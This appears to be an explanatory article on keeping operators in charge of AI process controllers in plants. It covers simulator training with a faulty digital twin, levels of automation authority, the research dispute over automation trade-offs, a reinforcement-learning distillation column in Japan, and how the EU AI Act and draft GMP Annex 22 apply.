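A simulator shows operators the twin's errors faster than normal work does. If the twin makes four recommendations a shift and 5% of them are wrong, an operator needs about 30 shifts to see six wrong ones, and may not recognise them all. A simulator can present six in an afternoon and then show the operator which ones they missed. The trainer should also explain that the twin is wrong far less often in real operation than in the simulator, or operators may reject good advice when they return to work.

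The exercises should include different kinds of failure, because each requires a different check. If a sensor is dirty, the operator can look at a second measurement. If the process is running on a new type of wood, the readings are all correct, and the operator has to know that the model wasn't trained on it. In another exercise, the twin could stop, so that the operator has to finish a grade change by hand. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and concluded that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, which would maintain skills that a yearly simulator course cannot.

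### From advice to closed-loop control

A plant can also influence operators' trust by choosing how much authority to give the software. The most important difference between the options is what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Authority | What the bleaching twin does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice** | Displays a recommended dose | The old dose continues |
| **Approval** | Prepares the change and makes it after a click | The old dose continues |
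| **Veto** | Announces the change and makes it after five minutes | The new dose takes effect |
| **Closed loop** | Changes the dose by itself within set limits | The new dose takes effect, perhaps unnoticed |

When an operator is busy with an alarm, a system that only advises or needs approval changes nothing, so the plant misses good recommendations but is also safe from bad ones. A system that acts unless vetoed, or that runs in a closed loop, carries out both. Approval seems a reasonable compromise as long as operators read what they approve, but after hundreds of good recommendations they may click out of habit, and approval then no longer protects the plant.

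Giving the digital twin more authority also leaves less evidence of how much operators trust it. When the twin only gives advice, the log records which recommendations the operator accepted, but in closed-loop operation it mostly records when somebody switched the controller off.

A mill could combine options, letting the twin adjust the dose by up to 5% during steady running and requiring approval for larger changes. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that such mixtures are normal and that ranking whole systems by level of automation is therefore often speculative. Plants combine controllers, protective devices and automatic programs, each with a different role. They also cite a report for US aviation regulators on airlines that had defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots. The airlines dropped the levels after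 some experience, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not form a single scale. Nobody at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling found the levels useful when a speaker asked.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Many researchers expect more automation to improve routine work but make people worse at recovering when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found this pattern. With more automation, people performed better and had less workload while it worked, but had lower situation awareness and did worse when they had to take over. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. For the bleaching twin, that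 would be the step from forecasting brightness to recommending a dose.

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and that in one of those four, military staff did tasks outside their expertise. They listed the four experiments' results alongside those of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators used procedures with four degrees of automation on a full-scope simulator. There, the degree of automation had no consistent relation to task performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts, and the effect was large (partial η² = 0.30).

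These results are weaker evidence against the trade-off than they seem. Only one of the five experiments, with air traffic controllers, has an entry for performance after people took over from the automation. It found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation, but one such result is not much evidence that professionals recover equally well at every degree. The nuclear operators' results count against the expected benefit for routine work and the expected loss of awareness, but their entry for recovery is blank.

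In 2020 Jamieson and Skraaning made the wider case in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same journal that the nuclear study was not a proper test. They objected to its kind of automation and its measure of situation awareness, and thought it might have been too small to detect an effect. They also argued that some of the operators' ratings supported the trade-off, and that the study did not measure routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning had listed their result as routine performance, so the two sides also disagree about which half of the claim the experiment tested.

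David Kaber's defence of levels of automation prompted Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier paper. He accepts that individual experiments conflict, but he wants more detailed models of automation because designers have nothing better. After 65 years of poor predictions, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help. They prefer to build prototypes and test them in realistic simulators.

The dispute matters less to a mill than it may seem, because the mill can test its own case. The student experiments give good reason to expect that recovery could suffer, although the nuclear results suggest that it may not. Operators can use the twin on a simulator, both with operator approval and in a closed loop, before it is made to fail without warning. The mill should compare how long they take to notice the failure as well as how well they recover, because an average over the whole exercise could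 hide a slow initial response.

### An AI in control of a distillation column

One of the best-known closed-loop deployments is at a chemical plant in Japan. In January and February 2022, the control-system supplier Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI trained by reinforcement learning run a distillation column for 35 consecutive days. In March 2023, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, announced that they had adopted the AI permanently after nearly a year of testing.

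According to the companies, ordinary automatic control could not manage the column, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand. The AI had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. The companies report that it did so through changes in the weather, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. They also report that the same model remained usable after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown.

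These statements come from a supplier and its customer, who both benefit from a success. The comparison with manual control does not show how much of the steam saving a better conventional controller could have achieved.

The announcements give much less detail about what the operators saw on their screens and how they could take back control of the valves. They say the AI relieved operators of manual work and mental strain, but not how often operators intervened or whether they were right to. Without that information, outsiders can judge the controller's performance but not whether operators trust it too much or too little.

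Bainbridge's argument applies to this column. The AI took over a task that conventional control could not handle and that depended on the judgement of experienced people. If the AI failed, their successors would have to do that task. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, if a heat exchanger slowly became dirty, the AI might maintain product quality by opening a valve a little further each week. A display showing how much further the valve can open would let operators notice the problem in time.

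### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page obliges the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to deliver it in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
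- stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it in a safe state.

The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. These demands are sensible, but the one about over-reliance is weak because it concerns awareness, and an operator who is aware of automation bias can still accept a wrong dose during an alarm flood. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. It also expects the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. In a plant, the operating company controls much of that context, including how many units each operator runs and how often operators practise.

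### Which plant systems the law covers

An AI system in a plant can count as high-risk in two main ways. It can be a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an outside assessment before sale.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only assists users, optimises performance or controls quality for reasons other than safety does not meet the first condition, but can still meet the second.

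A bleaching twin that advises on brightness is very unlikely to be high-risk under this definition, because a pulp mill is not on the list of critical infrastructure and the twin's purpose is to save chemicals and meet a quality target. A closed-loop controller that could overpressurise a vessel is harder to classify, because its failure could be dangerous even though its purpose is to save energy.

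For AI in infrastructure to count as high-risk, the company using it must also be one that its government has designated as a critical entity, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of draft guidelines. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one waterworks and not at another. The draft counts AI that works as a pressure sensor in a water system as high-risk, along with AI that detects anomalies in critical functions of a power grid. It excludes software that forecasts electricity demand and a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, as long as separate safety systems remain in operation. The European Commission says such examples are not exhaustive and may update them.

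The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. The dates moved partly because the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. The European Union also moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

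Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A waterworks that retrains its model every month therefore needs to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.

Whatever the risk, companies that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of staff training and the context in which staff use AI. Since the 2026 amendment, companies do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Simulator exercises with a faulty adviser would help a mill meet this duty, though the law does not require them.

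### The draft rules for medicines

Drug factories in the EU also follow the EU guide to good manufacturing practice. Regulators have proposed adding a part on AI, Annex 22, which is not in force. The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software company that serves drug makers, found no adopted version in August 2026, and its guide *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), updated on 19 October, still describes a draft.

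The draft would bar dynamic, adaptive or probabilistic models, including large language models, from critical manufacturing tasks. That would rule out using a twin for those tasks if it kept learning from operators' corrections while in use, but might allow one that engineers retrained and tested before each release. Operators of the retrained twin would still have to wait for their corrections to take effect, but they would at least know which version they were using.

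The restriction may change. Some respondents to the consultation supported allowing generative AI, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the exclusion. The agency scheduled a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026.
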